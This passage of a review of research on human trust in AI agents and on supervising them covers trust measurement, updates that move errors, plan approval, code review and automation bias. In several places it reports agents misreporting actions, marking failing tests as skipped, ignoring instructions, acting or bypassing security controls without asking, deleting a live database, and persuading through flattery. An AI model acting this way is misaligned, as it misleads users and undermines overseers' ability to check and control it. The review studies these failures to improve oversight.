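In a large market of agents, distrust could spread much faster than it does among people. Tomašev and colleagues warn that one failure could set off a cascade in which agents keep reassigning work until they overwhelm the market. A rival could also damage a good agent's reputation by reporting failures that never happened. The researchers suggest slowing down changes to reputation scores and making agents wait before they bid for a task again. But slower changes also give a bad agent more time to do damage.

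### Guidelines for teams with LLM agents

Designers who have no proof for the whole team can still follow good practice. Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026) drew up 24 guidelines in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, based on 481 recommendations from 93 research papers and a workshop with 15 experts. Ten more experts assessed a draft of the guidelines.

The guidelines cover a team's work from its formation to the end of a project, and divide responsibility among four parties. LLM agents should tell their teammates what they can and can't do, and give sources and signs of uncertainty so that people can check their output. Their human teammates should learn how to verify that output. Team designers should build agents as separate modules so that they can rearrange the team, and organisations should audit their teams periodically.

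To limit the spread of errors, several guidelines recommend that everyone be able to follow the work and that somebody correct agents that stray from the team's goals. Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that current LLM agents mostly coordinate by sending one another text, without the mutual accountability that human teams rely on, which makes it hard to stop one agent's error from reaching the next. They suggest adding outside controls, such as guards that enforce the team's rules and specialised agents that monitor whether the others follow them. Those monitors would need to make different mistakes from the agents they watch.

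The experts also changed some of the advice. They worried that step-by-step explanations could make people rely too much on an agent, so they replaced "explanations" with "information" in the guideline. One expert liked the idea of a database of past failures but said that "people tend to write really bad documentation".

The experts found the guidelines more relevant to coding and legal work than to a travel assistant. One asked of the travel assistant, "Who is the team here?" All 25 experts worked in academic institutions. The ten who assessed the draft rated its clarity and relevance, but the study did not measure whether teams that follow the guidelines make fewer mistakes.

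## Does people's trust match how well an agent performs?

A team can make good use of an accurate agent only if its members know when to trust the agent. Experiments suggest that people can learn this when they find out promptly whether the agent was right. They do much worse when they have to judge an agent by how convincing its work looks.

### How researchers measure trust

Researchers can ask people how much they trust an agent, watch how they use it, or record signals from their bodies.

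A questionnaire measures trust as people perceive it, and can be as short as one statement, such as "I can trust the agent", with a scale for agreement. But answering it interrupts people's work, and Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, warn that this can harm performance and so change the trust being measured. They add that a questionnaire at the end of a task records only an overall judgment.

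Reliance is easier than trust to observe without interrupting people. A researcher can count the recommendations a person accepts, or time how long the person takes over the controls. But people also accept recommendations because they are busy or tired, and a measure that suits one task may mean little in another.

Physiological signals such as heart rate, sweating and brain activity change from moment to moment, so they could show trust rising and falling while a person works. But a faster heartbeat may only reflect a heavier workload. Researchers therefore have to ask people about their trust and then look for signals that accompany the answers.

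In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) combined all three methods in an experiment with 12 people. Participants supervised a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. Its classifications were right 84 per cent of the time in some sessions and 67 per cent in others, and participants did not know which. They could check any classification, but checking took time away from their other task, which was choosing places on a map for the satellites to photograph.

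Each participant completed four sessions, and the task paused every 45 seconds for them to rate their trust on a slider, which produced 2,304 ratings. Sensors recorded their heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements and brain activity, and the software logged their clicks.

In a task like this, measures of trust can easily disagree. An operator may leave a classification unchecked because she trusts the system or because she is too busy with the map. Her clicks would look the same in both cases, but her slider ratings could be very different.

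Rindfuss and colleagues built a statistical model that estimated the slider ratings from the other data. Its typical error on held-back trials was about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is fairly accurate, but those trials came from the same 12 people as the trials used to build the model, and nobody has yet tested it on anyone new. Some participants gave consistently high or low ratings, and the model also used their answers to background questionnaires, so part of its accuracy may come from differences between people, not from changes in their trust. Bales and colleagues built a separate model for each of their ten participants because they expected trust to affect brain signals differently in different people.

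None of these measures shows directly whether trust is calibrated. A slider rating of 0.84 does not mean a person expects the system to be right 84 per cent of the time. Researchers usually compare people's ratings of better and worse agents, or ask people whether they trust a particular piece of work and then check whether it was right.

Even an attentive person needs time to learn which of two agents performs better. A six-minute trial in the satellite task included 24 classifications. The better system would get about 20 right and the worse one about 16. If errors fell at random, the worse system would do at least as well as the better one in about one in nine comparisons.

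### Errors that people can anticipate

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (2021), Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues tested whether the pattern of an agent's errors matters as well as their number. They had 30 people, mostly postgraduate students, defend cities from falling missiles in a computer game. An agent aimed the gun, and the player fired it and could take over the aiming at any time.

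Without a human player, two of the agents hit about 70 per cent of the missiles and two hit about 30 per cent. In each pair, one agent's aim was off in a consistent direction, such as above and to the right, and the other's was off in random directions. A fifth agent aimed perfectly. The table gives averages for 90-second rounds, with trust rated from 1 to 11.

| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Seconds the player spent aiming | Workload | Trust |
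|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| Reliable, systematic errors | 82% | 5.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Reliable, random errors | 72% | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Unreliable, systematic errors | 60% | 24.2 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Unreliable, random errors | 58% | 27.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| None | 64% | 25.1 | not reported | not applicable |

The two reliable agents performed equally well alone, but players raised the score of the one with systematic errors by about 12 percentage points and the score of the one with random errors by only about 2. This is probably because players could prepare for an error they expected. If the agent always aims too high and to the right, a player can move the aim down and to the left each time, but she has to spot each random error before she can correct it.

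Players did slightly worse with the unreliable agents than alone, and the pattern of the agents' errors made no difference to how much players trusted them. Trust ratings were so near the bottom of the scale that there was little room for a difference. Systematic errors still made the work slightly less demanding.

Trust correlated more strongly with how long players spent aiming (−0.80) than with how many missiles they destroyed (0.61). People may judge an agent partly by how much effort they have to put in when using it. However, the study covered only one game with one kind of error, and its participants were generally inclined to rely on automation.

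Daronnat and colleagues compared equally accurate agents, but simple arithmetic suggests that a predictable agent can be the better partner even when it makes more errors. Suppose one booking agent gets every ferry trip wrong, and ferries make up 10 per cent of a traveller's trips. Another agent gets a random 5 per cent of trips wrong. Checking a booking costs the traveller 1 and always reveals an error, which she can correct for free, but an error she misses costs her 50.

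With the first agent, she checks only the ferry trips, at an average cost of 0.1 per trip. With the second, she can check every trip at a cost of 1 each, or check none and lose an average of 2.5 per trip. Although the first agent makes twice as many errors, working with it costs a tenth as much as checking every trip with the second, but only after she has learned to check the ferry trips.

### When an update moves the errors

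What a user has learned about an agent's reliability may stop being true when the vendor updates the agent. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that a system's predictions about elderly patients are dependable. An update raises the system's overall accuracy from 95 to 98 per cent, but the new version makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts those predictions and makes worse decisions about some of these patients.

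Bansal and colleagues tested this with paid online workers who had to decide whether objects were defective. An AI assistant gave them answers that were right 80 per cent of the time. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also ask for the correct answer, which earned nothing. Always accepting also averaged zero, so workers could make money only by learning which objects the assistant got wrong, such as blue squares. They found this easier when the rule describing the errors was simple and the errors were not random.

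Halfway through 150 objects, an update raised the assistant's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. The teams did better when the update introduced no new errors, but when it moved the errors to other objects, they did worse than teams whose assistant had stayed at 80 per cent, because the workers had to learn a new pattern of errors.

The payments show why the disruption could outweigh the improvement. A worker who knows the old pattern perfectly accepts 80 answers in every hundred, all of them right, and earns 320 cents. In the worst case, all 15 of the updated assistant's errors fall among the answers she is used to accepting. Until she notices, she earns

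65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents per hundred.

Once she has learned the new pattern, she earns 340 cents per hundred objects, only 20 more than before the update. Every hundred objects she handles with the old habits costs her 300 cents, so she needs another 1,500 objects with the new pattern to earn that back.

Bansal and colleagues also measured the compatibility of an update, meaning the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained pairs of simple models, the first on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. In one pair, which predicted deaths in hospital, the second model was clearly better overall but had a compatibility of only 40 per cent. They showed that developers can gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy by penalising new errors during training.

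Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that updates made models fail on cases they had previously handled correctly, and that this happened more often when the overall improvement was small. The paper's training method reduced these new failures while mostly keeping the improvement. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found, across six updates to openly available models, that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers would go wrong, so users can't rely only on rechecking the cases where the old version was unsure.

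Users may not notice the change either. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that just telling people about an update can help repair trust after a failure. A notice listing the kinds of task affected would presumably help more, though the vendor would first have to identify them.

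### After a failure

Trust usually falls when people see an agent fail. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust in a robot as it delivered materials. The average score rose from 65.3 to 76.5 when the robot succeeded, dropped to 57.0 when it failed, and returned to 65.6 after it apologised with a sad face. People regained 44 per cent of the lost trust after the apology in this task, and 38 per cent in a second task. We can't tell from these scores alone how much trust would have returned without an apology.

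An agent's failure can also make people worse teammates. Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, had 54 people move boxes out of a simulated house with a robot. For half of them, the robot began to fail in the second game. The failures lowered people's trust in the robot, how much they liked it, and their own trustworthiness towards it, which includes their willingness to help. When teammates depend on each other, one failure could therefore lead to others.

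Experiments have tested whether robots can regain people's trust after a failure by apologising, explaining themselves, denying responsibility or promising to improve. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes the results as mixed, and says that these attempts did not restore trust to its earlier level when a robot failed repeatedly. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures add up.

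Promises are the riskiest of these. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, cite one experiment in which a promise raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that broke its promise lost more trust than one that had said nothing. They also cite evidence that robots restored trust better when they corrected a mistake immediately than when they waited for permission. By contrast, the students objected when OpenClaw sent an email without asking, perhaps because sending an email is hard to undo, unlike moving a misplaced object.

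Tabatabaei and colleagues ran an experiment with 54 people, who each solved six shape puzzles with a robot arm. In three of the puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. It made the same mistake three times for some people and three different mistakes for others. Repeating the same mistake damaged trust less than making different ones, which fits the evidence that people cope better with errors they can anticipate.

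The robot also reacted in different ways. It either carried on as if nothing had happened, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong but left the person to fix it, or named the fault, apologised and fixed anything that needed fixing. People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged the problem in either way, so admitting a problem seems better than saying nothing, even if the robot doesn't identify the fault.

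*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that users also broadly preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error, although they disagreed about what a chatbot should say after inventing a fact. All the users received some kind of apology, so the study can't show whether apologising is better than just correcting the answer.

*Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025) tested whether an agent repairs trust better when it gives up some authority as well as promising to improve. A promise alone doesn't limit what the agent can do next, so it can fail just as before. Thirty people each led a simulated search-and-rescue team with two robots, one of which they controlled. About four minutes into the mission, the other robot gave the person's robot an order without asking. It then promised to do better. For one group, it also gave up some of its authority, so that it recommended actions it had previously just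 announced, and a button let the person stop the two robots from working together.

Kroon found no significant difference between the groups, and average trust kept falling after both repairs. This is weak evidence that limits don't help, because an experiment with 30 people in total would probably have detected only a large effect. The last questionnaire also came at the end of the mission, when people had other reasons to be dissatisfied.

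Repairing trust isn't always good. If an agent fails because it is unsuited to the task, a person who trusts it less has learned something true about it. *When Robots Say No* cites an experiment in which the most effective explanation was to blame outside circumstances. A badly designed agent can give that explanation too, whether or not it is true.

### Do assurances improve people's judgement?

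Israelsen and Ahmed sort assurances into seven classes by how much they affect the way an agent works. Integral assurances, at one end, are part of the agent's core functions. Limiting a booking agent to routes simple enough for its user to follow would be near this end. Supplemental assurances, such as a confidence score beside each ticket, are at the other end. They have no direct effect on the agent's performance and are useful only if they lead people to make better decisions.

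*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) summarises a series of experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues on one such assurance, feedback about performance. People who had never used an automated aid tended to assume it was trustworthy. After using it and seeing its errors, they relied on it too little, even when it outperformed them. This underuse disappeared when people received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own. Seeing only the aid's errors had misled them, because they also needed to know how many errors they would have made themselves.

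Feedback also helps people stop trusting a bad adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an LLM, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four discussions, the LLM was always right for some people, always wrong for others and right half the time for the rest. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much people still trusted it.

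When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, they trusted the helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the helpful one 38 per cent, although Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Students in a preliminary test got only 47 per cent of the questions right, about the same as guessing, so participants had little chance of recognising bad advice by themselves.

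People relied heavily on the assistant from the start and became more cautious only when they saw evidence of errors. In another experiment, people trusted LLM advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent of the time. Flattery, which is no evidence of accuracy, was the tactic most closely associated with persuading people.

Many real tasks don't give such quick feedback. The traveller finds out on the day of her trip whether her ticket was right, but someone who follows an agent's pension advice may not know for decades whether it was good. For tasks like that, people have to depend on what the agent or its vendor tells them beforehand.

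One option is to state the agent's accuracy. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reviews earlier work in which most people trusted systems they believed to be highly accurate. Stating a figure is therefore effective, but it also lets a vendor win trust by exaggerating. Daronnat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people calibrated their trust better when they knew about an agent's errors, although too much detail overloaded them.

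A confidence score for each answer could help people decide which answers to check, but in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, the most accurate model's confidence was hardly any higher when it succeeded than when it failed. In research by Zhang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, confidence scores did help people calibrate their trust, but calibration alone did not improve their decisions. Calibration helps most when a person knows things the system doesn't.

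According to He and colleagues' review, explanations reduced excessive reliance in some experiments and insufficient reliance in others, with little consistency between settings. Explanations can also make people feel that they understand a system better than they do, and a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

Track records for particular kinds of task seem more promising, because agents are often good at one thing and poor at another. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes building them from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Gu's method groups the requests into 30 types and calculates how often each model wins on each type. A user would see how the system had classified her task, correct the label if necessary, and learn which model had the best record on that type. If people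 had often judged the answers to that type of task a tie, the system would take extra care, for example by asking her a question or having a second model check the work.

In Gu's tests on existing data, knowing the type of task improved predictions of which model would win. But nobody has tested whether the cues help users delegate better. A win also means only that someone preferred one answer to another, so both could have been wrong. A tie could mean both were excellent. Gu acknowledges that a high score could make people rely on an agent too much, and wants the display to include the model's limitations.

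Rabanser and colleagues also consider it an open question whether people would calibrate their trust better if they saw an agent's measured reliability instead of its own statements of confidence. They call for user experiments, including long ones that track people's trust as they gain experience.

### Plans that looked right

He et al. tested whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one when an agent shows it to them in advance. They analyzed data from 248 people who worked online with an LLM agent on six simulated everyday tasks. For each task, the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Three of the six plans had flaws.

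One group of 63 people could not edit the plans or intervene while the agent worked. They only said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Their answers can be worked out from the calibration scores, because the study counted a person as calibrated if they trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Agent got the right result |
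|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, these people trusted flawed plans almost as often as sound ones (86 per cent and 87 per cent). In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step and the agent always carried out only one. About half of the group still trusted the result.

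The study's way of scoring plans slightly understates people's judgement. The credit-card plan counted as flawed, but the agent usually succeeded with it, so trusting it was not unreasonable. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent tended to carry it out badly by choosing an itinerary that didn't match the request. Scoring people by the agent's results would still show poor judgement, because the agent's success rate ranged from 0 to 98 per cent while the share of people who trusted the plan stayed between 79 and 94 per cent.

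The other three groups could edit the plans, correct the agent as it worked, or both. Neither option made their trust significantly better calibrated overall. Editing helped some people fix the currency plan, but people also damaged sound plans. Letting people correct the agent raised its success rate on the trip to about 23 per cent. Taking part in both stages required more mental effort. People with more experience of automatic assistants tended to trust them more, and were slightly worse at judging whether the results were right.

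The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its success rates are a poor guide to how agents perform now. The finding about people may hold up longer, since a better agent's rare mistakes could be even harder to spot in a well-written plan. But the participants had little reason to be careful, because the money was simulated and they earned a bonus of only 5 pence for each good plan and each correct result. All three flawed plans were for the tasks that people had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of risk and plan quality.

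### No test of an explicit guarantee

None of these studies gave people an explicit guarantee and measured its effect on their trust. A stated accuracy comes close, but it isn't a guarantee without conditions and evidence. The button in Kroon's experiment let the person enforce a limit, but it was introduced after the robot had overstepped its authority, and it came with a promise.

In a direct test, researchers would give people the same agent with and without a guarantee, on a task where they had something to lose. The researchers would also need to ask what people thought the guarantee covered, because people might wrongly take a spending limit as evidence that the agent will choose the right train.

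## Can human supervision take the place of a guarantee?

The case for supervision is that a person who can approve, correct or stop an agent can limit the loss from its mistakes without a proof of its performance, and without knowing how often it makes them. Suppose the traveller's booking agent comes with no guarantee, but it can't pay for a ticket until she approves it. If she checks each ticket and rejects the wrong ones, she never pays for a wrong ticket, however badly the agent reasons.

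Supervision can replace a guarantee about the agent only if the supervisor catches enough of the agent's mistakes in time. For example, a confirmation button guarantees that the agent won't pay without the user's consent, but the user may still consent without noticing that the date is wrong.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

| Form of supervision | Main cost | What it can catch | Where it fails |
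|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | An interruption at every request | A harmful action before it happens | Mistakes spread over many harmless-looking actions |
| Approving a plan | One careful reading | A misunderstanding of the task | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Watching, with the power to interrupt | Continuous attention | Mistakes that develop slowly | Anything that happens within seconds |
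| Reviewing afterwards | Checking the result and the record | Mistakes that show in the result | Harm that nobody can undo |

Approving each action gives the tightest control, but it takes a lot of time. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and a careful answer takes 30 seconds, its user spends 100 minutes a day answering. If one request in a thousand is harmful, she has to read 999 harmless requests for each harmful one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Perplexity and Anthropic identify "approval fatigue" as a core weakness of this arrangement, because people get used to the prompts and stop reading them. Before Anthropic changed the default, Claude Code's users approved nearly all requests.

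Approving a plan takes much less time. *Waypoint* (2026) describes a coding tool, HULA, that requires engineers to approve a plan before it writes code. In one deployment they approved 82 per cent of its plans, but *Waypoint* notes that approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read them. When He and colleagues tested this directly, people trusted flawed plans almost as often as sound ones.

Watching an agent works only if it acts slowly enough for a person to intervene. At PocketOS, the live database was gone nine seconds after the agent sent its command, so an employee watching the screen would have had almost no time to react. Users can review an agent's work afterwards at any time, but at PocketOS they could only have learned what to restore.

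*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four supervision strategies with 48 people and a live web agent. According to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the choice of strategy had more effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on how well they corrected them. An arrangement that prevents problematic actions may therefore do more good than one that relies on a person to correct them.

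### How many mistakes do people catch?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people review an agent's code. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that an automatic check caught in two, and had a silent defect that the check missed in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing the work over.

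They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. For example, one program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 cases, people made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 cases, they produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise it.

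A check that catches only 39 per cent of failures hardly helps with an important task. In the earlier example, where failure costs 10,000 and a check costs 10, the agent needs a success rate of 99.6 per cent without supervision. A check that catches 90 per cent of failures lowers that to 97.3 per cent, but one that catches 39 per cent lowers it only to 99.5 per cent, which allows about five failures in a thousand tasks instead of four.

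The rate will differ from job to job. In this experiment, it ranged from 8 to 75 per cent between tasks. Participants had little to lose by missing a defect, but the agent produced faulty code in four of the six tasks, which gave them far more reason for suspicion than a good agent would. People might catch a smaller share of mistakes in ordinary work, where mistakes are rare.

### Time, information, competence and authority

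In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) use fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that putting a person "in the loop" achieves little by itself. The person has to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before damage is done.

Dissanayake's participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect, so the gap overstates how much it would help to spend longer reading. Time still limits supervision. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adjusted how closely they supervised partly according to time pressure, and several skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it took too long to read. A supervisor may also be away,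 which is why the designers of Electric Elves needed transfer-of-control strategies.

Showing people more of what an agent does doesn't always help them catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use a web agent that displayed each step it took. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, the person and agent together got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In another task, the agent recorded that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the participant read this and believed it, although the browser showed only two. A list of steps detailed enough to expose such errors is exhausting to read, and a summary can leave them out.

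More competent supervisors catch more errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Sometimes no supervisor is competent enough. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) reports that human experts correctly answer about 65 per cent of the doctoral-level science questions in a benchmark called GPQA, compared with about 94 per cent for the leading model. An expert who overruled that model whenever they disagreed would usually make the answer worse. This gap in ability matters less where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a proof that a computer can verify.

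A supervisor also needs the authority to act on what she finds. Passi and Singh warn that organisations can turn users into "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had no practical means of preventing. But a supervisor who has authority can still use it badly. In the DEFACTO fire simulation, some commanders with full authority over the engines saved fewer buildings than the agents did alone.

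### Why attention fades

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions and ignore evidence against them. It can lead people to act on bad advice or overlook a problem because the machine hasn't reported it. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so. In interviews, these pilots insisted that they would have reduced the power to idle instead.

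A related problem is automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little because it seems to be working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) describes the classic experiment, in which forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some people and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

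People were substantially worse at noticing a routine's failures when its reliability was constant. This complicates the design of agents, because an agent that behaves the same way every day is easier to plan around, but people may also be more likely to stop watching it. Complacency is most common when people have other work to do at the same time, and most people delegate so that they can do something else.

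Supervising an agent is also tiring. In a 40-minute simulated drive, people who monitored a partly automated car for hazards got worse at spotting them as the drive went on and reported high workload and stress.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It also finds that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, although some training programmes have reduced particular kinds of error. Adding a second person may not help either, since one study of pilots found that a second crew member made no difference to the bias.

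Seeing a failure seems to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake's participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents are hard to supervise, and that using them for a long time wears down the abilities people need to supervise them.

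They argue, in part, that agents' design leads users to approve requests by habit. A user wants the job finished but is also supposed to pause it when something looks wrong. The agent produces reasoning, commands and results faster than she can read them, then interrupts her for permission.

Supervising an agent also takes skill. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues expect agents to have the same effect. A programmer who seldom writes code gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it, and one who learned the job with an agent may never have acquired it. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people's understanding can deteriorate even as AI assistance improves their results.

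Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and use it to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would make careless approval even more likely.

The point about design has good support, including the experiments above. The evidence that supervisors deteriorate is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skills lost to other kinds of automation, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they don't track people supervising agents over months or years. In Dissanayake's experiment, people with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects, though a modest decline could easily go undetected in a sample of 36.

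One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

### What users complain about

People who delegate to agents every day describe many failures that a success rate would not record. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent had departed from the user's expectations of how it should do the work, and left out cases where it simply wasn't able to do it. An AI classifier found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted them into 23 categories,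 including these:

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Used far more resources than the task needed | 9.1% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
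| Asked for permission unnecessarily | 1.2% |

Some of these agents finished the job but still let the user down. One user wanted only advice on a piece of writing, but the agent started rewriting it. Another agent, asked to make failing software tests pass, marked them to be skipped. A third called a language model separately for each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have done. A tester who looked only at the final result might count all three as successes.

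The complaints also show weaknesses in two forms of supervision. Approving a plan is of limited use if the agent then does something else, and reviewing the work afterwards is unreliable if the reviewer depends on the agent's own report.

The percentages don't measure how often agents fail, because people post about what annoys them and the classifier missed about a third of the failures that human readers found. So Mittal and colleagues also questioned 73 experienced users, who each read scenarios for five of the categories. Before showing the scenarios, they asked the users to recall a failure, and only 36 described a specific one that fitted the definition. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

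The users expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). They rated bypassing a security control the most severe, at 4.24 out of 5. These are opinions about written scenarios, and nobody measured how often users overlook such failures in practice. If the users are right, supervision works better on minor failures than on serious ones.

Of the users who had experienced a failure, 36 per cent said they would change the agent's instructions afterwards, which was the group's most common answer. Users who had only imagined a failure were more likely to say they would restrict the agent's permissions. This difference is unfortunate, because restricted permissions are more dependable than instructions.

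### Can better design make supervision work?

Better displays have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin's group built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right, which could do harm. The test was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy.

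Another approach is to ask fewer questions at better moments. Suppose an agent takes 30 one-minute steps, makes at most one error, and has to redo everything from that error onwards. Each check takes the user a minute and always reveals an error if there is one.

- With a single check at the end, the agent redoes 15.5 steps on average after an error.
- With a check after every ten steps, it redoes 5.5. The two extra checks are worth their two minutes if the chance of an error is above 20 per cent.
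- With a check after every step, it redoes only one. But the 29 extra checks take longer than the 14.5 minutes they could save.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a fuller model of this trade-off and tested it with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Checks during the task reduced completion time by 13.5 per cent compared with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. This saving of time doesn't necessarily mean that people caught more errors.

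Where a mistake could do lasting harm, the timing of human review should depend on the action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents record low-risk steps for a later check and ask before taking irreversible or ambiguous ones. It also recommends using drafts, trial runs and a recycle bin where the task allows. If irreversible actions were as rare as in Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, a user would have to approve about eight actions in every thousand, few enough to read each one properly.

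Supervision comes closest to replacing a guarantee when the agent must pause for human approval before any irreversible action, especially if each request is easy to check, like the date and price on a ticket. But something has to identify the irreversible actions, and an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy won't ask for approval. The pause is more dependable if the payment service or database host imposes it.

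Mitchell and colleagues suggest that supervisors regularly do the work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks to stay capable. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether supervisors catch them, though the researchers acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance. They give no measurements of how much these steps would improve supervision.

Some evidence suggests that feedback helps. Halfway through Dissanayake's experiment, participants saw how their first three programs had really performed. They fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects before this feedback and 51 per cent after it. They recognised more of the defects, although they didn't check more often. Practice and the expectation of a trap may explain some of the gain, since the experiment had no comparison group without feedback. Planted errors would give supervisors similar feedback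 in jobs where they seldom learn what they missed.

Automated checks could also show supervisors where to look. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a test of whether monitoring programs can find the important choices an agent made without telling its user, such as an assumption about an incomplete request, and point to the evidence. If these programs worked, a supervisor could examine a few decisions instead of a long record. She would still depend on them to find the right decisions, and she might stop looking elsewhere.

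### The legal duty of oversight

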